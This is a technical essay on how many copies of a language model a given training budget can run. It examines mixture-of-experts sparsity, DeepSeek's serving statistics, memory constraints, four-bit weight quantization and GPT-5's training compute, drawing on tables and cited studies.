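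| Study and MoE design | Training compute (FLOP) | Dense: tokens per parameter | MoE: tokens per active parameter | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 1 of 32 experts active | 10^20 | 5.7 | 37 | 6.5 |
| | 10^21 | 5.1 | 20 | 4.0 |
| | 10^22 | 4.7 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Tian and colleagues, 4 of 64 experts and a shared one active | 10^20 | 29 | 68 | 2.4 |
| | 10^21 | 24 | 65 | 2.8 |
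| | 10^22 | 19 | 62 | 3.2 |

In both studies, the best ratio is a few times higher for MoE models than for dense models, but the difference shrinks as budgets grow in one study and widens in the other. Ludziejewski and colleagues get dense ratios of about 5, far below Chinchilla's 20, so their absolute numbers are a poor guide for other developers' models. DeepSeek-V3's budget is more than 300 times larger than 10^22 FLOP, so extrapolating either trend to it would be a guess.

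Charts by Abnar and colleagues suggest that the best number of training tokens per active parameter is roughly three times the dense value when one expert in eight is active, and six times when one in thirty is. Meta estimated that about 41 tokens per parameter was best for its dense 405-billion-parameter model, so a comparable sparse model would do best with roughly 120 to 250 per active parameter. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400. By this rough estimate, DeepSeek overtrained it by a factor of two or three, much less than the factor of 75 that Meta gave for Llama 3 8B.

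The ratio also determines how many more copies a run of fixed size can support. At 10^22 FLOP, the best dense model in the study by Ludziejewski and colleagues has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens. Its run supports 1.5 times as many copies. The formulas of Tian and colleagues give a factor of 1.8 for the same budget. These gains are smaller than Ling-mini-beta's factor of 7 because part of the benefit goes into improving the model instead of reducing the compute needed to run it.

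### Tasks on which sparse models do worse

A sparse model can match a dense model's loss and still do worse on some tasks. Abnar and colleagues compared sparse and dense models on tests of language understanding, common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension. Models with the same loss mostly did equally well, however sparse they were, but the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, where the model answers questions about a passage.

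Abnar and colleagues suspect that such tasks depend more on the amount of computing per token than on stored knowledge, but say that this needs further analysis. They cite Jelassi and colleagues (2024), who found that adding experts kept improving memorization, while performance on complex reasoning levelled off. In Abnar and colleagues' own experiments, MoE models gained more than dense ones from writing out their reasoning before answering, which gives a model more computing per question. If a sparse model has to write more tokens to do equally well, each copy finishes fewer tasks, which offsets part of the gain in copies.

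The tested models were small, trained with at most 10^21 FLOP, and the best number of active parameters grows with training compute. Abnar and colleagues therefore think the weakness might fade in larger models. DeepSeek-V3's results are at least compatible with this, since it did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report, including mathematics and programming.

### A day of DeepSeek's service

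In early 2025 DeepSeek published an overview of the system that serves V3 and R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures for 24 hours on 27 and 28 February. The service used an average of 226.75 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. It received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. It reused working memory stored on disk from earlier requests for 342 billion of the input tokens, so it had to process only the other 266 billion.

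The output was 1.9 million tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second per copy, twice the speed used for the earlier counts, 1,814 chips were running about 97,000 copies at any time. DeepSeek valued the chips at $2 an hour each, or $87,072 for the day, which is about 90 cents per copy.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same type for about 57 days, counting all 2.788 million GPU hours. By the 3D identity, those chips should process 44.4 trillion tokens in the same time, or 9.1 million a second, which would be enough for about 450,000 copies at 20 tokens a second. At the service's actual rate, they would run only 110,000 copies, about a quarter as many.

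Counting input tokens as well as output tokens closes most of this gap, because the identity covers all the tokens a model processes. The service processed 266 billion new input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. Scaled to 2,048 chips, together these come to 5.7 million tokens a second, 63% of what the identity gives.

Slow writing accounts for most of the rest. SourcePulse's *open-infra-index*, a summary of DeepSeek's published software, gives 73,700 input tokens a second for a machine that reads and 14,800 output tokens a second for one that writes. These rates fit the day's totals almost exactly if 42% of the machines were reading, 58% were writing, and the input rate includes the tokens found on disk. Excluding those tokens, a reading machine processed about 32,000 tokens a second, close to the 35,000 that the identity implies, while a writing machine ran at less than half the implied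 rate.

| On 2,048 chips | Tokens per second | Equivalent copies at 20 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3D identity | 9.1 million | 453,000 |
| DeepSeek's service, output only | 2.2 million | 110,000 |
| DeepSeek's service, output and new input | 5.7 million | 284,000 |
| All machines writing, at DeepSeek's rate | 3.8 million | 189,000 |
| All machines writing, at the SGLang team's rate | 5.7 million | 285,000 |

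The last row comes from a group outside DeepSeek. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes serving the model on 96 H100 chips. Each eight-chip machine processed 52,300 input tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second, and the output figure is about 50% higher than DeepSeek's. Longer texts slow generation, and the test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, while output tokens in DeepSeek's service had an average of 4,989 tokens before them.

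Reading takes less of the chips' time when a copy rereads the same documents, as an agent does with the record of its own work, because much of the earlier processing can be loaded from disk instead of repeated.

DeepSeek's numbers are also averages over a day with uneven demand. The service used 278 machines at its peak. At night, DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

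### Why all the experts must sit in memory

For each token, DeepSeek-V3 does no more arithmetic than a dense model with 37 billion parameters, but it takes up 18 times as much memory. The router chooses experts only when the token arrives, so all of them must already be in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the dense model would fit on a single H800 chip, while DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a machine with eight of those chips.

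Fetching the parameters from memory is a bigger problem than storing them. With a dense model, a chip that serves 100 copies can use each parameter it fetches for 100 tokens. In an MoE model, different tokens need different experts. If all experts are equally likely to be chosen, eight tokens together use about 57 of the 256 experts in a layer, 32 tokens use about 163, and 128 tokens use nearly all of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise notes that the number of parameters to fetch grows almost in proportion to the number of requests until it approaches the full 671 billion.

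Each expert receives only one token in 32, so an operator must process 32 times as many tokens at once to use each fetched expert as efficiently as a dense model's parameters. An H800 can do roughly 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and each parameter needs two operations per token, so an expert should handle about 300 tokens per step to keep the arithmetic units busy. This requires nearly 10,000 copies writing at the same time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the load is usually no more than 256 tokens per expert and that memory access is the bottleneck when the model is writing. This helps explain why DeepSeek's writing machines fell so far short of the identity.

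Each copy needs its own KV cache, so this many copies don't fit on a few chips. DeepSeek shrank the cache with multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 0.07 megabytes per token, roughly half as much as for Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model. At the average text length of 4,989 tokens, each copy's cache takes 0.35 gigabytes. A chip used for writing in DeepSeek's service handled about 90 copies, so their caches took up around 32 of its 80 gigabytes.

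The number of copies falls in proportion as texts get longer. At 128,000 tokens, a copy needs 9 gigabytes, so a chip with 60 gigabytes free could hold only six. Each expert would then process far fewer tokens per step, leaving the arithmetic units idle more of the time.

### The advantage of a large operator

DeepSeek handles these limits by spreading the experts over many chips. In the setup its technical report describes, the smallest unit for reading has 32 chips and the smallest for writing has 320. Each writing chip holds one expert per layer and receives tokens for it from across the unit. Some chips hold the shared expert and duplicates of the busiest experts. Each chip therefore fetches very few parameters per step and has most of its memory free for caches.

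A rough calculation shows how much the number of chips matters. Suppose every copy is processing a text of average length and the operator needs memory only for one set of parameters and the copies' caches.

| 80-gigabyte chips | Memory left for caches | Copies that fit | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 49 gigabytes | 140 | 16 |
| 16 | 609 gigabytes | 1,740 | 109 |
| 320 | 24,900 gigabytes | 71,000 | 222 |

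With nine chips, the parameters take up nearly all the memory. The figures are upper limits, since real systems duplicate some parameters and need memory for other purposes. DeepSeek ran 90 copies per chip, well below the limit for a large unit. But an operator with only a few hundred copies to run gets much less out of each chip than DeepSeek does, and may be better off with a dense model.

Ludziejewski and colleagues used their formula to calculate the best number of experts for a given amount of memory, when only one expert is active per token. They assumed 16 bits per parameter and a cache of 16,000 tokens.

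| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 gigabytes (a consumer graphics card) | 80 gigabytes (one H100) | 640 gigabytes (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

A developer with a large training budget but little memory should train the largest model that fits and use all its parameters for every token. With more memory, sparse designs are better again. The lower rows are extrapolated well beyond the experiments, whose models had at most 5 billion parameters.

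Spreading the experts out also adds traffic between chips, because each token's numbers have to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back in each of the 58 layers. At 20 tokens a second, a copy has less than a millisecond per layer for the arithmetic and both transfers. In training, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines to reduce this traffic. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that hardware designers should now focus less on speeding up the attention step and more on fast connections between chips and an even load on the experts. As the title *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* suggests, a model with the lowest loss for its FLOP may not be the best one for a real cluster.

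Operators can also run more copies by running each one more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that larger batches let the same chips generate more text in total but deliver it more slowly to each user. DeepSeek chose a speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second. Copies that had to generate 100 tokens a second would need smaller batches, which reduce total output more for sparse models than for dense ones.

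### Sparsity in open models

Open MoE models differ considerably in sparsity. The last column shows how many 80-gigabyte chips are needed to hold the parameters alone, at 8 bits each.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Chips to hold the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 18% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 9 |
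| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion | 10% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% | 3 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 2025 | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 5% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 9% | 1 |

Small sparse models avoid much of the memory problem. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fits on one chip with room for caches, and it takes less than half as much compute per token as Llama 3 8B.

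The largest models have become harder for small operators to run. DeepSeek V4, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as V3. At 8 bits each, the parameters alone fill 20 chips, not counting the working memory each copy needs, though storing them in fewer bits would reduce the number of chips. Serving such a model well also takes a lot of software work. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report a 100-fold improvement in V4's measured serving performance within 26 days in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. A cluster may therefore be able to run considerably more copies of the same model a few weeks after its release.

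## gpt-oss: storing weights in about four bits

Mixture-of-experts models need less compute per token but take up a lot of memory. A developer can shrink them by storing each parameter in fewer bits. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI made this possible by quantizing the experts, which hold 98% of the parameters, to 4.25 bits per parameter. At the usual 16 bits, the model would need three such chips.

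### Rounding a block of weights

Four bits give only 16 codes. In MXFP4, the number format OpenAI chose, these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To fit a model's weights (its parameters) to this range, the format divides them into blocks of 32 and gives each block a shared scale. The scale is a power of two stored in 8 bits, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits.

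Suppose the largest weight in a block, by absolute value, is −0.70. Dividing 0.70 by 6 gives 0.117, and the scale is the next power of two above that, 0.125. The table shows six of the block's 32 weights.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Nearest four-bit value | Weight in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2.48 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| −0.12 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | +0.0125 |
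| −0.22 | −1.76 | −2 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| −0.70 | −5.60 | −6 | −0.75 | −0.05 |

The average error here is about an eighth of the average weight. Many of these errors cancel out because each layer adds up thousands of products. An unusually large weight causes larger errors in the rest of its block. If one weight in the block were 7, the scale would have to be 2, and every weight in the table would round to zero except the last, which would round to −1.

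Nvidia's NVFP4 format reduces this problem by using blocks of only 16 weights and a more finely graded scale (Nvidia 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*). The format takes about 4.5 bits per weight. Another common format, INT4, uses evenly spaced whole numbers.

### Rounding after training or during it

The simplest approach is post-training quantization, in which a developer rounds the weights of a finished model. Better methods choose the rounded weights so that each layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*). One such method, GPTQ, appears in several of the experiments below.

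Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training so that the model can learn to compensate for the rounding. At each step, the program runs the model with rounded weights and applies the corrections to a precise master copy. This saves no training compute, as Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, because the chips still do the multiplications at high precision. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with four-bit expert weights only in post-training, the stage in which the model learned to reason and use tools.

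Low-precision training also rounds the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Chips that support the low-precision format can then multiply in it, which makes the training itself faster.

### How many copies the saved memory holds

gpt-oss-120b's parameters would take up 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but the released file takes up 65. An operator can use the 169-gigabyte difference to hold the KV caches of more copies.

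Half of the model's 36 layers attend to the whole text, and the other half attend only to the last 128 tokens. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a copy's cache takes 0.3 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens and 4.7 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The freed memory can therefore hold the caches of about 560 more copies at 8,000 tokens each, or about 35 more at 128,000.

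The next table counts only the memory for one set of parameters and the caches, so real systems would hold somewhat fewer copies.

| 80-gigabyte chips | 8,000 tokens, 16-bit weights | 8,000 tokens, 4-bit experts | 128,000 tokens, 16-bit weights | 4-bit experts, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not fit | 49 | does not fit | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 580 | 1 | 36 |
| 8 | 1,360 | 1,920 | 86 | 121 |

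Quantization helps small operators most. On eight chips the number of copies rises by only 41%, and an operator who spreads one set of parameters over hundreds of chips gains almost no capacity, because the parameters already took up a small part of the total memory.

Large operators gain more by quantizing the KV cache, since storing it in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the number of copies that fit in the same space. Going below 8 bits is riskier. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a method called KVQuant lowered one reasoning model's average score by 1.7 points with a four-bit cache and 5 points with a three-bit one. With a four-bit cache, another method, QuaRot, lowered the same model's average from 63 to 6, but lowered a different model's by less than a tenth of a point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using four bits only to store and multiply the part of the cache that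 the model uses to find relevant passages in a long text.

OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, equivalent to running 240 chips for a year. Grouped into 30 eight-chip machines, those chips have enough memory for 57,500 copies of the model, each with a text of 8,000 tokens, or 240 copies per chip. With the weights stored in 16 bits, they would hold 40,700. If each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, the copies on a chip need only 7% of the useful speed that Meta got from each chip when training Llama 3.1 405B, so memory capacity limits the number of copies long before arithmetic does.

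### Memory traffic and arithmetic speed

Copies that write faster run into a different limit, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory. When one copy runs alone, the chip reads 10.3 gigabytes of weights per token at 16 bits and about 5 gigabytes in the released model. The reduction is only twofold because the attention and output layers, which hold nearly a third of the active parameters, stay at 16 bits. When many copies run together, the chip has to read nearly all the experts at every step, and the reduction approaches the full factor of 3.6.

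Long texts reduce this gain. At 128,000 tokens, a copy has to fetch up to 4.7 gigabytes of its own cache for every token it writes, nearly as much as the weights.

Using four-bit numbers also speeds up the arithmetic on some chips, but not on the H100, which has no four-bit arithmetic and must convert the weights to a larger format before multiplying. Nvidia's newer GB200 multiplies four-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones and twice as fast as 8-bit ones. The GB300 multiplies them six times as fast as 16-bit numbers and three times as fast as 8-bit ones. These are peak rates, and they apply only if the activations are in four bits too. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the H100's generation of chips. They do the main calculations in 8 bits but store activations and send them between chips in four, which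 saves memory and traffic without speeding up the arithmetic.

### The effect on the two figures

The 3D identity assumes that an operation takes the same chip time in training and in use. If a developer trains a model at 16 bits and runs it at four bits on chips like the GB200, each operation takes up to four times less chip time in use, so the chip time spent on training could generate as many as 12D tokens instead of 3D. For Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained at 16 bits, the full fourfold reduction would raise the number of copies that could run for a year from 143,000 to about 570,000.

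The next table shows the limits for a fixed model and training text, relative to doing everything at 16 bits. It assumes that arithmetic is the only constraint.

| Bits in training | Bits in use | Chip time for training | Copies per chip | Copies per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |

If training also moves to four bits, the number of copies per training run returns to its original level, because the run takes a quarter of the chip time. Each chip still runs four times as many copies as it would at 16 bits.

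### Training in four bits

Real training runs are still far from the last row. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on about 4.5 trillion tokens, which was only about 20% faster overall than training at 16 bits. Training still kept the weights at 16 bits and the master copy at 32, and used four-bit numbers only for the multiplications in some layers. With that speedup, a developer who also runs the model at four bits would get about 3.3 times as many copies per training run, keeping most of the fourfold gain.

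Early evidence suggested that four bits were too few for training. Kumar and colleagues found that lower precision makes a model behave as if it had fewer parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

P is the number of bits for weights, activations and attention, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. Fewer bits allow a larger model or more text for the same compute, but each parameter contributes less. The best compromise in their experiments was 7 to 8 bits, regardless of how much compute was used for training. They expected that going below four bits would require models more than four times as large. They kept the model's design fixed, and warned that changing it could close much of the gap.

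Nvidia used several such changes to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. It kept 16% of the main layers at 16 bits because training failed when every layer used four bits. It also spread unusually large numbers over their neighbours before rounding, and rounded the training corrections up or down at random so that the errors averaged out. For most of training, the loss was less than 1% higher than in an 8-bit run, and at the end it was slightly more than 1.5% higher. The four-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It scored about 3 points lower on programming, a gap that Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

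Nvidia has since used the method for a much longer run, to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. To check the results, it copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens at 16 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the four-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This understates how much four-bit training raises loss overall, because the copies had themselves been trained in four bits before they switched to 16.

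MXFP4, with its larger blocks, is harder to train in. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b needed 20% more training steps with a plain version of the method than with 16-bit training to reach the same loss. Stopping weights from flipping back and forth between two rounded values reduced the extra steps to 5%.

### Overtrained models are harder to round

Two studies from 2024 suggested that overtrained models lose more performance when their weights are rounded to four bits. If so, the gains from overtraining and quantization can't simply be multiplied.

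Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and rounded them with GPTQ. They fitted the increase in loss with

increase = C × (D^c / N^d) × e^(−P/g)

where P is now the number of bits after rounding, and C, c, d and g are fitted constants. The exponents c and d are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues think that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, and that each rounding error then destroys more. For their most heavily overtrained models, the damage eventually grew faster than the benefit of the extra text, so further training made the rounded model worse.

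Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found the same tendency in Pythia, a family of open models. They rounded more than 1,500 versions with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at different points in training up to 206 billion tokens. Their formula is

increase = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

Doubling the training text raises the damage by 44%, doubling the model's size lowers it by 15%, and going from four bits to three multiplies it by nearly five. The next table shows the predicted amount of training text at which the damage reaches a certain level. If loss rises by 0.2, the model gives the correct next token about 80% of its former probability.

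| Parameters | Increase of 0.2 at 3 bits | Increase of 0.2 at 4 bits | Increase of 0.5 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.11 trillion tokens | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | 0.30 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 70 billion | 1.0 trillion | 17 trillion | 70 trillion |
| 405 billion | 2.6 trillion | 48 trillion | 196 trillion |

For Llama 3 8B and its 15 trillion tokens, the formula predicts an increase of about 0.4. That is at least eight times the difference in predicted loss between this model and Chinchilla, and would cancel the benefit of overtraining. But Ouyang and colleagues fitted this formula only to the Pythia versions, and 15 trillion tokens is over 70 times as many as any of those were trained on. They found that the same form of formula also fits Llama and Qwen models, with constants fitted separately to those models.

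### The role of the learning rate

Later work on much longer training runs has weakened this conclusion. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded hundreds of saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, Hugging Face's heavily overtrained 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens. It rose sharply again only when Hugging Face began to lower the learning rate near the end.

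Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate after different amounts of text. The damage was about the same each time. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, the damage grew with the amount of text. When they instead held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly for a 70-million-parameter model and not at all for a 160-million-parameter one.

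The same objection applies to the Pythia results. Ouyang and colleagues compared versions saved at different points in one run, so the later versions had lower learning rates as well as more training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suspect that small changes to a model's weights do more harm after the learning rate is lowered. Springer and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they fine-tuned overtrained models.

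A developer still needs to lower the learning rate to get a good model, so rounding still harms finished models. But the damage does not have to keep growing with the amount of training text. In the experiments, higher learning rates reduced it, as did averaging the weights of several saved versions of the model.

### Whether quantization-aware training removes the damage

Quantization-aware training removes most of the damage at four bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, trained models of 74 to 595 million parameters with simulated four-bit rounding from the start. The damage still grew with the amount of training text, but slowly. From 10 to 100 billion tokens, it rose by 22% when they rounded both weights and activations, and by 43% when they rounded only the weights. In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, the damage more than triples over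 the same range.

The formulas of Chen and colleagues, extrapolated to Llama 3 8B with blocks of 32, predict that loss would rise by only 0.016 with four-bit weights and by 0.036 with four-bit weights and activations. By the replicated Chinchilla formula, the model would then perform like a 16-bit model with about 6.2 billion parameters in the first case and 4.6 billion in the second. Those smaller models would also need less memory and compute than the 16-bit original, so at equal quality the fourfold gain in copies shrinks to about threefold where memory for weights is the limit, and to about 2.3-fold where arithmetic is. These figures are rough, since Chen and colleagues tested only up to about a billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

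*Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (Dremov, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested a more practical schedule, in which ordinary training is followed by training with simulated rounding. Across 757 runs, some with more than 10,000 tokens per parameter, four-bit models came close to the quality of full-precision models trained on the same number of tokens. Overtrained models needed simulated rounding for a larger share of training. The paper's formula puts the best share at 16% for a four-bit model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at 44% for one trained at Llama 3 8B's ratio. A developer who plans for four bits from the beginning can therefore overtrain a model and still quantize it, but has to simulate rounding for a large part of the run.

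### Models released in four bits

Several developers add the rounding only in post-training, as OpenAI did. Moonshot AI used INT4 for the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models with New Techniques* gives the file size as 594 gigabytes, compared with a terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. Eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold the newer model with 46 gigabytes to spare. The earlier model needs 13 such chips.

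Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the four-bit version writes roughly twice as fast, and gives all test scores for that version. The model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the speed-up "lossless" and says it applies in low-latency mode, when a chip serves few requests at once and spends most of its time fetching weights. A service handling many requests at once might gain less.

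DeepSeek also trained V4's experts with simulated four-bit rounding during post-training. The model used the real four-bit weights whenever it generated attempts for reinforcement learning, so quantization sped up part of training too.

### Reasoning and long tasks

Moonshot chose quantization-aware training because reasoning models write long answers, and rounding a finished model's weights often makes such answers much worse. Rounding can also make the answers longer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1. Rounding its weights to three bits after training cut its score on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and raised the average length of its reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. For the same number of tokens, the three-bit model solves about an eighth as many problems as the 16-bit original. Even if three-bit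 weights allowed 5.3 times as many copies (16/3), those copies together would solve about two-thirds as many problems as the 16-bit ones.

This is an extreme case, with a very small model and only three bits. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 76 combinations of models, methods and bit widths and finds that the damage depends heavily on model size, method and task as well as on the number of bits. According to *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), four bits are also the best choice for a fixed amount of memory when questions contain errors or unusual wording, because the memory saved can go to a larger model.

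Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and NVFP4 versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super on long agentic tasks and reports their scores and average number of tokens per attempt.

| Test | Tokens per attempt, 16 bits | Tokens per attempt, 4 bits | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 142,589 | 138,151 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 76,219 | 69,523 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
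| GDPval (professional work) | 52,043 | 52,563 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 24,569 | 23,414 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 15,552 | 14,394 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

The four-bit model's attempts are not longer on average, so the number of finished tasks rises by nearly the same proportion as the number of copies. The largest loss, about a tenth of the score, is on Terminal-Bench, but the gain on GDPval is almost as large, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

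Training on long texts may even reduce the damage from rounding a model's weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded SmolLM3 to three bits after each stage of its training. The damage fell after the stage that taught it to handle longer texts, then rose again after the next stage, which taught it to reason.

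## GPT-5: a smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but has not published the model's size or the amount of text it trained on. Outside estimates based on hardware, prices and test scores suggest that GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, and makes up for its size by reasoning at length before it answers. The same chips can run more copies of a smaller model, but each copy finishes fewer tasks if it writes more tokens per task.

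### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT before GPT-5 took roughly 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. A news article, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

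Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, developers found ways to use far more reinforcement learning in post-training. Tripling post-training compute now improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost much less because post-training used so little compute to begin with. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. A developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

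OpenAI could have used the same methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had too little time, because each reinforcement learning experiment takes more compute on a larger model, and good training tasks take a long time to make. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

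The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI doesn't estimate GPT-5's training compute, but judges that it was very likely lower than GPT-4.5's. Estimates for GPT-4.5 also disagree. In its list of large models, Epoch AI infers from test scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its figure for GPT-4. On models whose compute is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

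The hardware suggests a larger run. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at the useful speed Meta got from H100s, the run used 1.1 to 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the goal of the run was "another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the range estimated from the hardware. The notes also list GPT-4.5's price as $150 per million output tokens, ten times GPT-4o's, and suggest that the price reflects the model's size.

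The hardware estimate makes Epoch AI's claim about GPT-5 more plausible. Most of the best models released since GPT-4 were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, a limit of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 was similar, its training compute was clearly below the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 but close to the estimate from test scores.

These figures are for the final training run only. Epoch AI believes developing GPT-5 took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore had more chips for running copies than one would infer from the final run alone.

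The effect of a tenfold cut in pretraining compute on the number of copies depends on whether the developer shrinks only the model or the training text as well. If only the model shrinks, by a factor of ten, each unit of compute runs ten times as many copies, so a training run with a tenth of the compute supports about as many copies as before. If the model and text both shrink by a factor of 3.2, as the 20-token rule suggests, each unit of compute runs only 3.2 times as many copies, and the training run supports about a third as many as before.

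### Frontier models of 2026

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. It cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

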